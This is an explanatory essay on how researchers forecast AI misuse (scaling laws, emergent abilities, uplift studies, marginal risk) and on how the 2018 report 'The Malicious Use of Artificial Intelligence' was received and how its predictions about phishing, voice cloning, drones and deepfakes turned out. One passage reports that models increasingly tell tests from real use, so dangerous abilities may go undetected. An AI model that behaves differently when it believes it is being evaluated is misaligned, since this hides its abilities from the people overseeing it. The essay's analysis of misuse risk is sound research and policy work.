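# Early warnings about the misuse of AI, and how they were received

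## How researchers predict misuse from trends and early demonstrations

Since 2018, researchers have warned that increasingly capable AI systems would help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and make chemical or biological weapons. They usually gave these warnings before such misuse had happened, so they had to argue from how quickly the systems were improving and what early versions could do in tests. Governments, companies and other researchers then had to decide how much to trust these predictions.

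*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to harm others. It is hard to prevent largely because of *dual use*, which means that the same capability of a technology can serve beneficial and harmful ends. For example, security engineers have long looked for software flaws with "fuzzers", tools that feed a program odd inputs until something breaks. A company can run a fuzzer on its own product to find and repair a hole, but a criminal can run the same tool on the same product and keep quiet about the hole. The criminal needs only one hole that works, while the company has to worry about all of them, but the company can look first and knows its own code.

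General-purpose AI models spread this problem across many fields at once. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says that because other people adapt these models, their effects on society are harder to reason about than those of a system with one well-specified purpose. Monitoring what customers ask for has limited use, because a request to find bugs in code, for example, looks much the same whoever sends it.

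### The chain behind a warning

Almost any warning of this kind rests on five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *The model improves.* This needs comparable measurements over several generations of models.
2. *It gains a harmful ability.* This needs a test of that ability, or of something very close to it. A better average score on school exams won't do.
3. *Someone who wants to do harm obtains it.* Here the evidence concerns price, safeguards and access, and also whether such people exist and are trying. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, makes access easy.
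4. *That person succeeds where they would otherwise have failed.* This needs a comparison with similar people who lack the model.
5. *Defences do not keep up.* This needs evidence on how fast defenders repair, filter and detect, and on how much the same models help them.

Suppose a forecast depends on five claims, and the forecaster gives each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. People who find each claim plausible tend to overestimate this combined chance. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 87%.

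*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack. Each model estimates the expected annual loss from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The team estimated the loss first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers with AI. The AI available at the time raised the estimate in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise.

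The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the team prompted language models to play the experts and had one person check the answers for implausible values. The human experts' estimates also varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The team's more durable point is that testing only what a model can do gives a developer an imperfect proxy for risk, because it leaves out the attackers, the targets and the damage.

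### Scaling laws

The claim that models will keep improving has the best support of the five, and much of that support goes back to one paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and measured how well each predicted text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The measure, called the *loss*, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

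The team found a *scaling law*, a measured regularity by which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data or training computation grows. For size it has the form

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary) and $N_c$ a constant of about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$ that the team fitted to its results. The law assumes enough data and enough training.

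Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or about 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16%. Another tenfold increase lowers it by the same proportion, while doubling the size lowers it by about 5%. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 at 1.5 billion parameters and about 1.93 at 15 billion. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token therefore rises from roughly 10% to a little over 14%.

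Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amounts of data and computation, with trends that held over more than six orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the trends flattening at the upper end, though they noted that this must happen eventually. Before paying for a bigger training run, a company could therefore estimate roughly how much it would improve the model.

These results are now out of date. The constants depend on how the team tokenized its text, and the exponents describe models from 2020.

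### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A lower loss does no harm by itself, so a warning needs to name an ability, and the scaling law does very little to predict abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with models of the time. Versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, another model, Gopher, scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion.

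A smooth average loss can hide sudden jumps in particular abilities because it covers an enormous range of text, of which three-digit addition is a tiny part. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where the average for a season is much easier to predict than a particular day. They chose harmless examples, but warned that harmful abilities could arrive the same way.

They also described another source of surprise. A model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

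*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gave sudden jumps in model performance their usual name, emergent abilities. In these cases, performance stays near chance until models reach some critical scale and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the scaling law. If that is right, the small models that researchers can test cheaply are a poor guide to the harms of large ones.

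It may not be right. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently, it gets the answer right with probability $p^5$:

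| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The left column could rise steadily from one model to the next while the right column seems to jump suddenly. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In a large collection of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

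Others replied that the jumps don't all go away. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a continuous measure, and still found a turning point once the loss dropped below a certain level. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes a much larger analysis by Sun and Wang, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across two sets of publicly ranked models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other.

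Even if every jump were an artefact, prediction would still be hard. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, question by question. On the benchmark it uses as an illustration, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it might write, closely tracked training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers counted only the listed options, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the link further. This happens because a bigger model gives more probability to the right answer but may also give more to a plausible wrong one, and the scaling law covers only the right one.

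The dispute about metrics matters less for misuse than its intensity suggests. An attacker's program either works or it doesn't, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one. But the critics did show that a smoother measure, taken early and on enough test cases, can reveal that an ability is developing, provided someone has thought to measure it.

### Where forecasting stands in 2026

Some forecasting now works quite well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that earlier researchers made results on five familiar benchmarks over 80% predictable from training runs that used 0.01% of the target model's computation. They used the kind of continuous scores that critics of emergence had recommended. But these benchmarks test general knowledge, common sense and short programming tasks, and nobody has shown that the ability to break into a defended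 network can be predicted in the same way.

Most public forecasts extend past trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that training computation is growing four- to fivefold a year and that time horizons are doubling about every seven months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that a model completes with a stated probability. The paper also lists the usual ways such trends become unreliable: models reach the top of a benchmark, test questions leak into the training data, or developers optimise for the score.

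Trends can also change pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. In April 2026, the group reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

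Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have expected about a seventh of the decline that followed.

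Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure and agree on limits that none of them crosses until they can understand and monitor their models better. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This is the same position as in 2022, although he has far better data. Davidmanheim objects that companies split text into tokens differently, so the same loss means different things at OpenAI and at its competitor Anthropic.

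Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with a more basic difficulty in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, on text, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A summary on a Japanese news site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives his examples. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149.

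Measurement problems make it hard to forecast from the capability index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same step anywhere on the scale. Without equal units, growth that looks exponential may partly reflect how capability is measured. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of why that had not worked. It concludes that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target is concrete, the observations are comparable, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the measuring instrument.

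Researchers are also finding it harder to measure what models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this difficulty for the abilities that matter to AI research in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

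On this evidence, a forecaster in late 2026 can be confident that models will keep improving for a while, perhaps faster than the last trend implied. Predicting when they will gain a particular harmful ability is still mostly a matter of judgement. People still need a number, and some legislators have used training computation as a stand-in for danger, as in California's SB 1047.

### Trends, demonstrations and uplift studies

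Trend extrapolation supports little beyond the claim that models improve. But it takes little effort, and it is the only kind of evidence that can give years of warning.

A *demonstration of capability* is more specific. Researchers get a model to do the harmful thing, or a safe stand-in for it, and report the success. One success refutes the claim that it can't be done, but it does not show how often the model succeeds, how much the experts running it contributed, or whether an attacker would have needed a model at all. A failed attempt proves even less, since a better prompt or better tools might have worked.

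A *controlled uplift study* tests whether an AI system enables people to succeed at a harmful task they would otherwise have failed. *Uplift* is how much better people do at such a task with the system than without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such a study for biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulation of a core sequence of steps, with or without access to a model, and researchers measure how much access raises the success rate.

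Studies that compare novices working with and without a model are slow and costly, and small ones can mislead. If 10 of 50 people succeeded without the model and 15 of 50 succeeded with it, the uplift would be ten percentage points, from 20% to 30%. But with groups this small, a standard 95% interval would run from about 7 points worse to about 27 points better. A newspaper could report "no significant effect" and a worried scientist could report "50% more successes", and both would be describing the data correctly. The result also applies only to the model, safeguards and novices tested, and a stronger model may be on sale by the time the study appears.

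Trends give vague evidence of misuse years in advance. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, are precise but can come after the decision they should have informed. Researchers therefore based many early warnings on a trend and a demonstration, and relied on argument for the remaining steps to actual misuse.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected to how misuse was being predicted and asked what open-weight models add to existing dangers. *Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, make possible. If a chatbot explains something about a dangerous pathogen that is already on public websites, the marginal risk may be close to zero, even if the explanation is accurate and alarming.

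Kapoor and colleagues say a misuse analysis should do six things: name the threat and who would carry it out, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of what the new models add, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They said that none of the six could show an increase in risk on its own, though this did not make the studies wrong.

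Their worked example is the flaw-finding program. They judged the marginal risk low because fuzzers and free attack toolkits already existed, they knew of no attackers who had successfully used open-weight models to automate the search for flaws, and defenders could use the same models to extend their own searches. They reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people, because open-weight models could be adapted to a particular person, non-experts could use them easily, and victims had already come forward.

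The February 2024 judgement on flaw-finding depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and spending money to use them, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved. Any of these conditions could change. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting more evidence of attackers using AI in real cyber operations. This is a reason to repeat the same six checks rather than quote the old answer, though it doesn't refute the 2024 assessment, which concerned one technique and one class of model.

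A weakness of measuring marginal risk is that the result depends on the baseline. A new model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but very little compared with last year's model, which anyone can already download. Ten releases in a row could each add little risk over the one before, yet together make an attack far easier. Anyone who claims that the marginal risk is small should therefore state their baseline, and for judging a long series of releases, a fixed baseline from before the models existed is safer.

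### What it means for a warning to be received

People often say that a warning was ignored, or heeded, as if those were the only options. Four things are worth separating.

Reporters, officials or other researchers *notice* a warning when they discuss it. They *believe* it when they change their own estimate of the danger, which is a stronger condition because many people discuss a claim to dismiss it. People *act on* a warning when they do something they would not otherwise have done, such as when a company delays a release or a ministry pays for a testing team. They act on it *effectively* only if the harm ends up smaller than it would have been.

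Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Adding safeguards before knowing whether the danger is real is one response to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

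The effectiveness of safeguards is the hardest to establish. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that count doesn't show whether the frameworks reduced risk. Murray and colleagues argue that developers cannot know how much their safeguards have reduced risk if they measure only capability.

A good warning can also prevent the misuse that would have shown it was right. Suppose a researcher warns that criminals will soon be able to exploit a flaw in hospital software. The hospitals fix it, no attack comes, and a year later the researcher looks like an alarmist.

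A quiet year after strong prevention provides little evidence about whether a warning was right. Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real, and a real threat has a 90% chance of causing visible harm if nobody acts. A quiet year without any action should then lower the estimate that the threat is real from 50% to about 9%. But if the hospitals acted well enough that even a real threat had an 80% chance of producing a quiet year, the same quiet year should lower the estimate only to about 44%.

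Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the disaster was averted, though, and if that claim is always accepted, no outcome can count against a forecaster. There may be other reasons the disaster didn't happen. The model may never have gained the ability, criminals may not have been interested in using it, or older tools may have worked well enough that AI changed nothing.

When a predicted harm doesn't occur, the claim that the warning prevented it needs its own evidence. Somebody must have acted before the harm was due, and the action must have blocked a specific step leading to it, for example by repairing the flaw in question. A declaration of concern isn't enough. The claim is much stronger if hospitals that skipped the repair were attacked, or if defenders can point to attempts that the repair stopped. It is also stronger if the forecaster said in advance what would happen with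 and without a response. The claim is hardest to support when the warning gave no date and named no AI capability, because nobody can say when it should have come true.

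## The 2018 report on the malicious use of AI

The first wide-ranging warning about AI misuse appeared in February 2018. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm people, and how to prevent this. Their evidence consisted of some trends and a few demonstrations, with almost no cases of actual misuse.

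*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. After months of research, the finished report had 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). The institutions included research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, the AI company OpenAI, a digital rights group and a Washington security think-tank. Two of the OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic. Two other authors, Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar, worked for a security company and had built AI tools that got past defensive software, so some of the demonstrations were the authors' own. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and published Cussins's summary, partly funded the report.

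The report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. It considered only deliberate harm, and left out mass unemployment, accidents and competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. The five-year limit makes the report easier to judge than most warnings, because the period ended in February 2023.

### From the properties of AI to three predictions

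The report's evidence of rapid progress came mostly from work on images. In about five years, the best systems had gone from labelling around 70% of test photographs correctly to 98%, against a human benchmark of 95%. Computer-generated faces had gone from crude to nearly photographic between 2014 and 2017. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cautioned that researchers tend to work on problems that look tractable, so fast progress on popular tasks is weaker evidence about other tasks than it seems. It also noted that much of robotics had hardly advanced.

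They then listed what makes AI useful to an attacker. A trained system is often *efficient*, meaning it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. It is often *scalable*, meaning it can do the task many more times if given more computing power or copied. A face-recognition system built for one camera can monitor many for far less than the wages of people doing the same work. Some systems outperform every human, as they already did at chess and Go. AI also lets people act anonymously and at a psychological distance. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon to kill a person does not have to be present or see the victim.

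AI software spreads quickly too, and at the time other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. An attacker can slip misleading examples into the data a system learns from, or change a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

From these properties the authors derived three predictions.

1. *Existing threats expand.* Cheap systems let more people afford an attack, and scalable ones let each attacker strike more often. Victims who were not worth the trouble become worth it. Anonymity and distance might also make more people willing to attack.
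2. *New threats appear.* Some exploit abilities that people lack, such as imitating anyone's voice or steering every drone in a large swarm. Others exploit the weaknesses of AI systems, and if one server controls many robots, a single attack could make them all fail together.
3. *The character of threats changes.* Attacks become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and more of them exploit flaws in AI.

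The report predicted that all this would happen unless people developed adequate defences, which makes its predictions hard to prove wrong. It gave no probabilities or rates. It also made the very safe prediction that attempts at misuse would grow along with the use of AI in general, just as criminals had taken up electricity and computer networks.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that defenders would do well where the fix is visible, needs little coordination and suits existing incentives, as when a software company uses AI to find its own flaws first. Protecting people from manipulation would probably be much harder than protecting computers. Governments and big companies would be able to protect themselves, while small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on the protection built into common products.

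### The example of spear phishing

Phishing means trying to trick someone into giving up information or money, usually with a message that appears to come from somebody trustworthy. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one victim. The attacker finds out what interests the victim, who their friends and colleagues are, and what a plausible email from one of them would look like. This works better than sending everyone the same message, but it takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between sending a generic message to many people and tailoring messages to a few.

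Some invented figures show what automation does to that choice:

| Method | Cost per message | Chance of success | Cost of trying 1,000 people | Expected victims | Cost per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message to everyone | $0.0001 | 0.01% | $0.10 | 0.1 | $1 |
| Tailored by hand | $10 | 5% | $10,000 | 50 | $200 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.10 | 5% | $100 | 50 | $2 |

If the average victim loses $100, tailoring messages by hand costs more than it brings in, so a sensible criminal reserves it for people who are rich or well connected. With AI, the same tailored message is profitable against almost anyone, and the criminal no longer needs to speak the victim's language. Even if the AI wrote much worse messages than a human and succeeded only 0.5% of the time, a tenth of the human's rate, the cost per victim would still be only $20.

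The best evidence that AI could automate tailored phishing came from researchers at the security company ZeroFox. In 2016 they demonstrated a fully automated system that wrote tweets to suit each user's interests, and many of the users clicked on a link that could have been malicious. The report also cited Russian hackers who had sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. If people did this by hand, it must have taken a lot of work, so there was demand for a method that needed less labour. The authors knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, but they noted that such attacks could be hard to recognise, since an email written by software may look like any other.

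### Recommendations, and a challenge to openness

The authors made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
2. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they work on, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual use. From computer security it could take *red teaming*, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find the holes.
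4. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

The first two recommendations addressed a concern raised at the workshop. Policymakers who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, and researchers who feared bad rules might avoid the subject, leaving policymakers even less informed. The diagnosis is sensible, but the recommendations name no agency, budget or deadline, so it is hard to say whether anyone has carried them out.

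The proposals on openness were more contentious. AI researchers normally published their results for everyone, often with the code. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised the question of whether they should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons, as computer security researchers keep a flaw quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it. Its ideas included assessing the risks of certain papers before publication and sharing sensitive work only with organisations that met security and ethical standards. It also suggested "central access", in which customers use a model through its provider's service without receiving the model itself.

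The report made no firm proposal and acknowledged that well-resourced attackers could steal what researchers withheld, and that companies might cite misuse as a pretext for protecting commercial secrets. Later practice nevertheless followed these ideas more closely than the formal recommendations. OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and central access became the usual way to sell the strongest models, though companies also had good business reasons to choose it.

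### What the press and critics made of it

The report contains several short stories about the near future. In one, a cleaning robot of the brand used by a German ministry follows the ministry's own robots inside, sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, and explodes. In another, criminals use AI to keep finding new ways for ransomware called WannaLaugh to get into old phones and laptops. The authors wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and that some might not be technically possible within five years.

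The publicity was less restrained than the report. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* warned of "clear and present danger" and of rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade, although the report looked only five years ahead. Belfield, one of the Cambridge authors, kept to five years in his own account. The technology site Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* gave the period as "five to ten years". Its writer also complained that readers already knew some of this, wished the authors luck in promoting a "culture of responsibility", and guessed that the warnings would be ignored until people felt the effects themselves.

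Gizmodo also carried the most useful objection, which, unlike most criticism of such warnings, made a clear claim and gave a date. It came from Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the web security company High-Tech Bridge. He said criminals already used simple machine learning, but they succeeded because organisations neglected basic security, and AI only sped things up. He added that defenders had AI too, and that developing it took long and expensive investment that criminals could rarely afford. He therefore saw no substantial AI risk in the digital world for "the next five years at least".

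### The House of Lords and the government's reply

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, set up a committee on AI in June 2017. According to the UK Parliament's *What are the dangers of artificial intelligence* (2017), the committee scheduled a hearing for 28 November that year on whether AI made new kinds of cyberattack possible. Brundage and colleagues published their report three months after that date.

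The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. The report opens with an imagined day in the life of an ordinary person, who gets an email asking for bank details in a perfect imitation of her partner's style. A footnote there cites the February report. The pages on criminal misuse rely on witnesses instead, though one of these was the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Brundage worked, which had told the committee about automated spear phishing.

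Within two months, the committee also repeated a statistic from the February report, apparently changing it from a forecast to a claim about the present. Both documents cite a poll at Black Hat, a large security conference. Brundage and colleagues reported that 62% of respondents predicted attackers would use AI within 12 months. In the committee's version, 62% thought hackers were already using machine learning.

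When committee members visited Cambridge, researchers there suggested that around 1% of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should stay unpublished. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, preferred "principles and guidelines" to fixed rules because 3D printers, for example, can make illegal guns but also produce medical advances. The committee recommended that public funders refuse to pay for AI research until applicants had explained how others might misuse it and what they would do to prevent that. It did not ask for anything to stay secret. It was also surprised that the government's interim cybersecurity strategy mentioned the opportunities of AI but none of the risks, and asked for the final version to cover both.

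Ministers answered in June, in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, agreed with the recommendation on grants, but said its existing peer review process already assessed ethical issues and would take concerns about AI into account. The government promised to consider the risks of AI in the cybersecurity strategy, and said it was already researching disinformation, including AI's role in it.

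Politicians repeatedly raised the issue of faked speeches. In September Lord Haskel, a Labour peer, asked for the government's view of AI imitations of speech and images in politics. The exchange appears in *Political Influence* (2018) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. The minister, Lord Ashton, said he had seen no evidence that such techniques had successfully interfered with British democracy. Like Brundage and colleagues, he pointed out that once convincing fakes exist, a person caught in a genuine recording can call it a fake. Another peer asked when the government would stop looking into the matter and act. Lord Ashton replied that a White Paper on online harms, a formal statement of planned policy, would come out that winter.

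The Lords debated the committee's findings on 19 November. The committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, opened by saying that its evidence suggested the risks of AI could be avoided or reduced, and called the government's reply a "mixed scorecard" (Hansard, 2018). In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, the astronomer Lord Rees accurately summarised the February report and said he expected the contest between cybercriminals and defenders to become "still more expensive and vexatious". Lord Henley, the minister who closed the debate, did not respond to Rees's points. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), he talked about skills, visas, research funding and ethics, and recalled that governments had once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of early motor cars.

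None of these documents shows that an official acted because of the February report. Officials noticed it, and some peers evidently believed it. The committee's recommendation closest to the report's concerns drew on evidence gathered largely before the report existed. Some of that evidence came from the same circle of researchers, who may have had more influence than their report did. The broader subject did not hold much attention either. Lord Holmes, who had sat on the 2018 committee, recalled in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* that out of everything the committee offered the press, journalists wanted the line about killer robots. In June 2026 he was still asking the government for a general AI law (Hansard, 2026).

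### Phishing and voice cloning

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* expected phishing to be automated within five years, but most of that automation came too late to fall within that period. In 2018 no program could write fluent, relevant prose about a stranger on request. ChatGPT could, but OpenAI didn't release it until November 2022, three months before the five years ended.

Two years after that, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of their argument. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they had AI tools research 101 volunteers online and write to them. 54% of those who received a fully automated message clicked on the link, the same share as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. With only about 25 people in each group, the tie between the AI and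 the experts could easily be luck, but the gap between 54% and 12% is too wide for that. The table above shows the same pattern, with the AI as good as the human.

Click rates are lower under other conditions. When Reuters worked with Heiding in 2025 to send chatbot-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked. Even after a click, a bank or browser may still stop the fraud. In their 2026 report for governments, Bengio and colleagues considered the use of AI in scams well documented but found little systematic data on how common or damaging it is. The mechanism that Brundage and colleagues described is therefore real, but its share of total losses remains unclear.

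Kolochenko's prediction of five quiet years was roughly right for phishing, but his reasoning was less accurate. He assumed that criminals would have to pay to develop AI. Instead, they used systems that other people had paid for, as the February report's point about rapid spread implied.

Voice cloning came sooner. A start-up called Lyrebird was already selling imitation voices when the report was written, and the report said there was no obvious reason why such voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a fraudster who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer blamed voice-imitation software, but nobody published proof. In July 2023, just after the five years ended, a peer who had recently reviewed Britain's surveillance law said that speech synthesis and fake images could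 deceive people "more cunningly" (Hansard, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

By 2025 the prediction about quality had very nearly come true. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognised the clones about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages.

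### Flaw-finding and drones

In 2018 there was little evidence that programs could find software flaws on their own. The US defence research agency DARPA had held a contest in 2016 between programs that attacked other systems and defended their own, and the winner then did badly against human experts. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" still predicted rapid improvement. AI took longer than five years to find serious flaws in real software routinely, but Bengio and colleagues describe a later competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities. That competition was for defenders, which fits the WannaLaugh story, where big companies benefit first and criminals catch up a year or two later. Automated hacking, which requires exploiting flaws as well as finding them, has developed a good deal since 2018.

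The predictions about drones have held up worst, at least as predictions about AI. Six months after the report came out, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a rally where Venezuela's president was speaking. The authors had feared this kind of attack by a small group, but the drones needed no AI, and the Islamic State had used cheap drones to drop explosives before 2018. Coordinated swarms appeared later. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described Ukrainian units using software that let a handful of drones coordinate among themselves when to strike. This was built by an army at war, and was far smaller than what the authors had imagined, which included thousands of micro-drones and swarms that pick individuals out of a crowd by their faces. The argument that software is cheap to copy was always weaker for physical attacks, because they also need hardware, and every unit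 costs money.

### Synthetic video

The report was right about the technology for faking video but largely missed its main victims. Its scenario was political, with realistic footage of state leaders making inflammatory remarks they never made. The Lords committee imagined a similar case, in which an MP appears on video attacking her party leader and says that somebody has copied her face into the footage.

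In late 2017, while the report was being written, Reddit users began putting other people's faces into pornographic films and calling the results "deepfakes". The report described this in a paragraph near the end of its discussion of politics. It presented the films as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see, and as an example of how websites can respond, because Reddit and others had begun to crack down on them. It did not discuss how the films affected the women whose faces appeared in them.

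Deeptrace, a company that tracked such videos, counted 14,678 of them online in 2019, 96% of them pornographic. So this harm was well established within the five years, and it kept growing afterwards. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 realistic AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

Fraud took longer to appear. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described how an employee of the engineering company Arup had paid out about $25 million after a video call on which all of his supposed colleagues were fake. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had suggested that chatbots might "eventually" pose as another person in a video chat, but the case came a year after the report's forecast period ended.

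Political fakes have appeared. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, though it was clumsy and he quickly denied it. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2026 that people use AI for manipulation, but not yet widely. Their conclusion is weaker evidence against the political warning than it looks, because it would be difficult to measure a general loss of trust in recordings, or to count the politicians who escape blame by calling a real recording fake.

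The White Paper that Lord Ashton had promised came out in April 2019 and led to the Online Safety Act of 2023, which among other things made it a crime in England and Wales to share a faked intimate image of someone without their consent. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had said that the websites' crackdown probably slowed the spread of deepfakes among less skilled users. By January 2026, users of the social network X were making them without any skill, by asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary photographs. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation under the 2023 Act.

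## OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019

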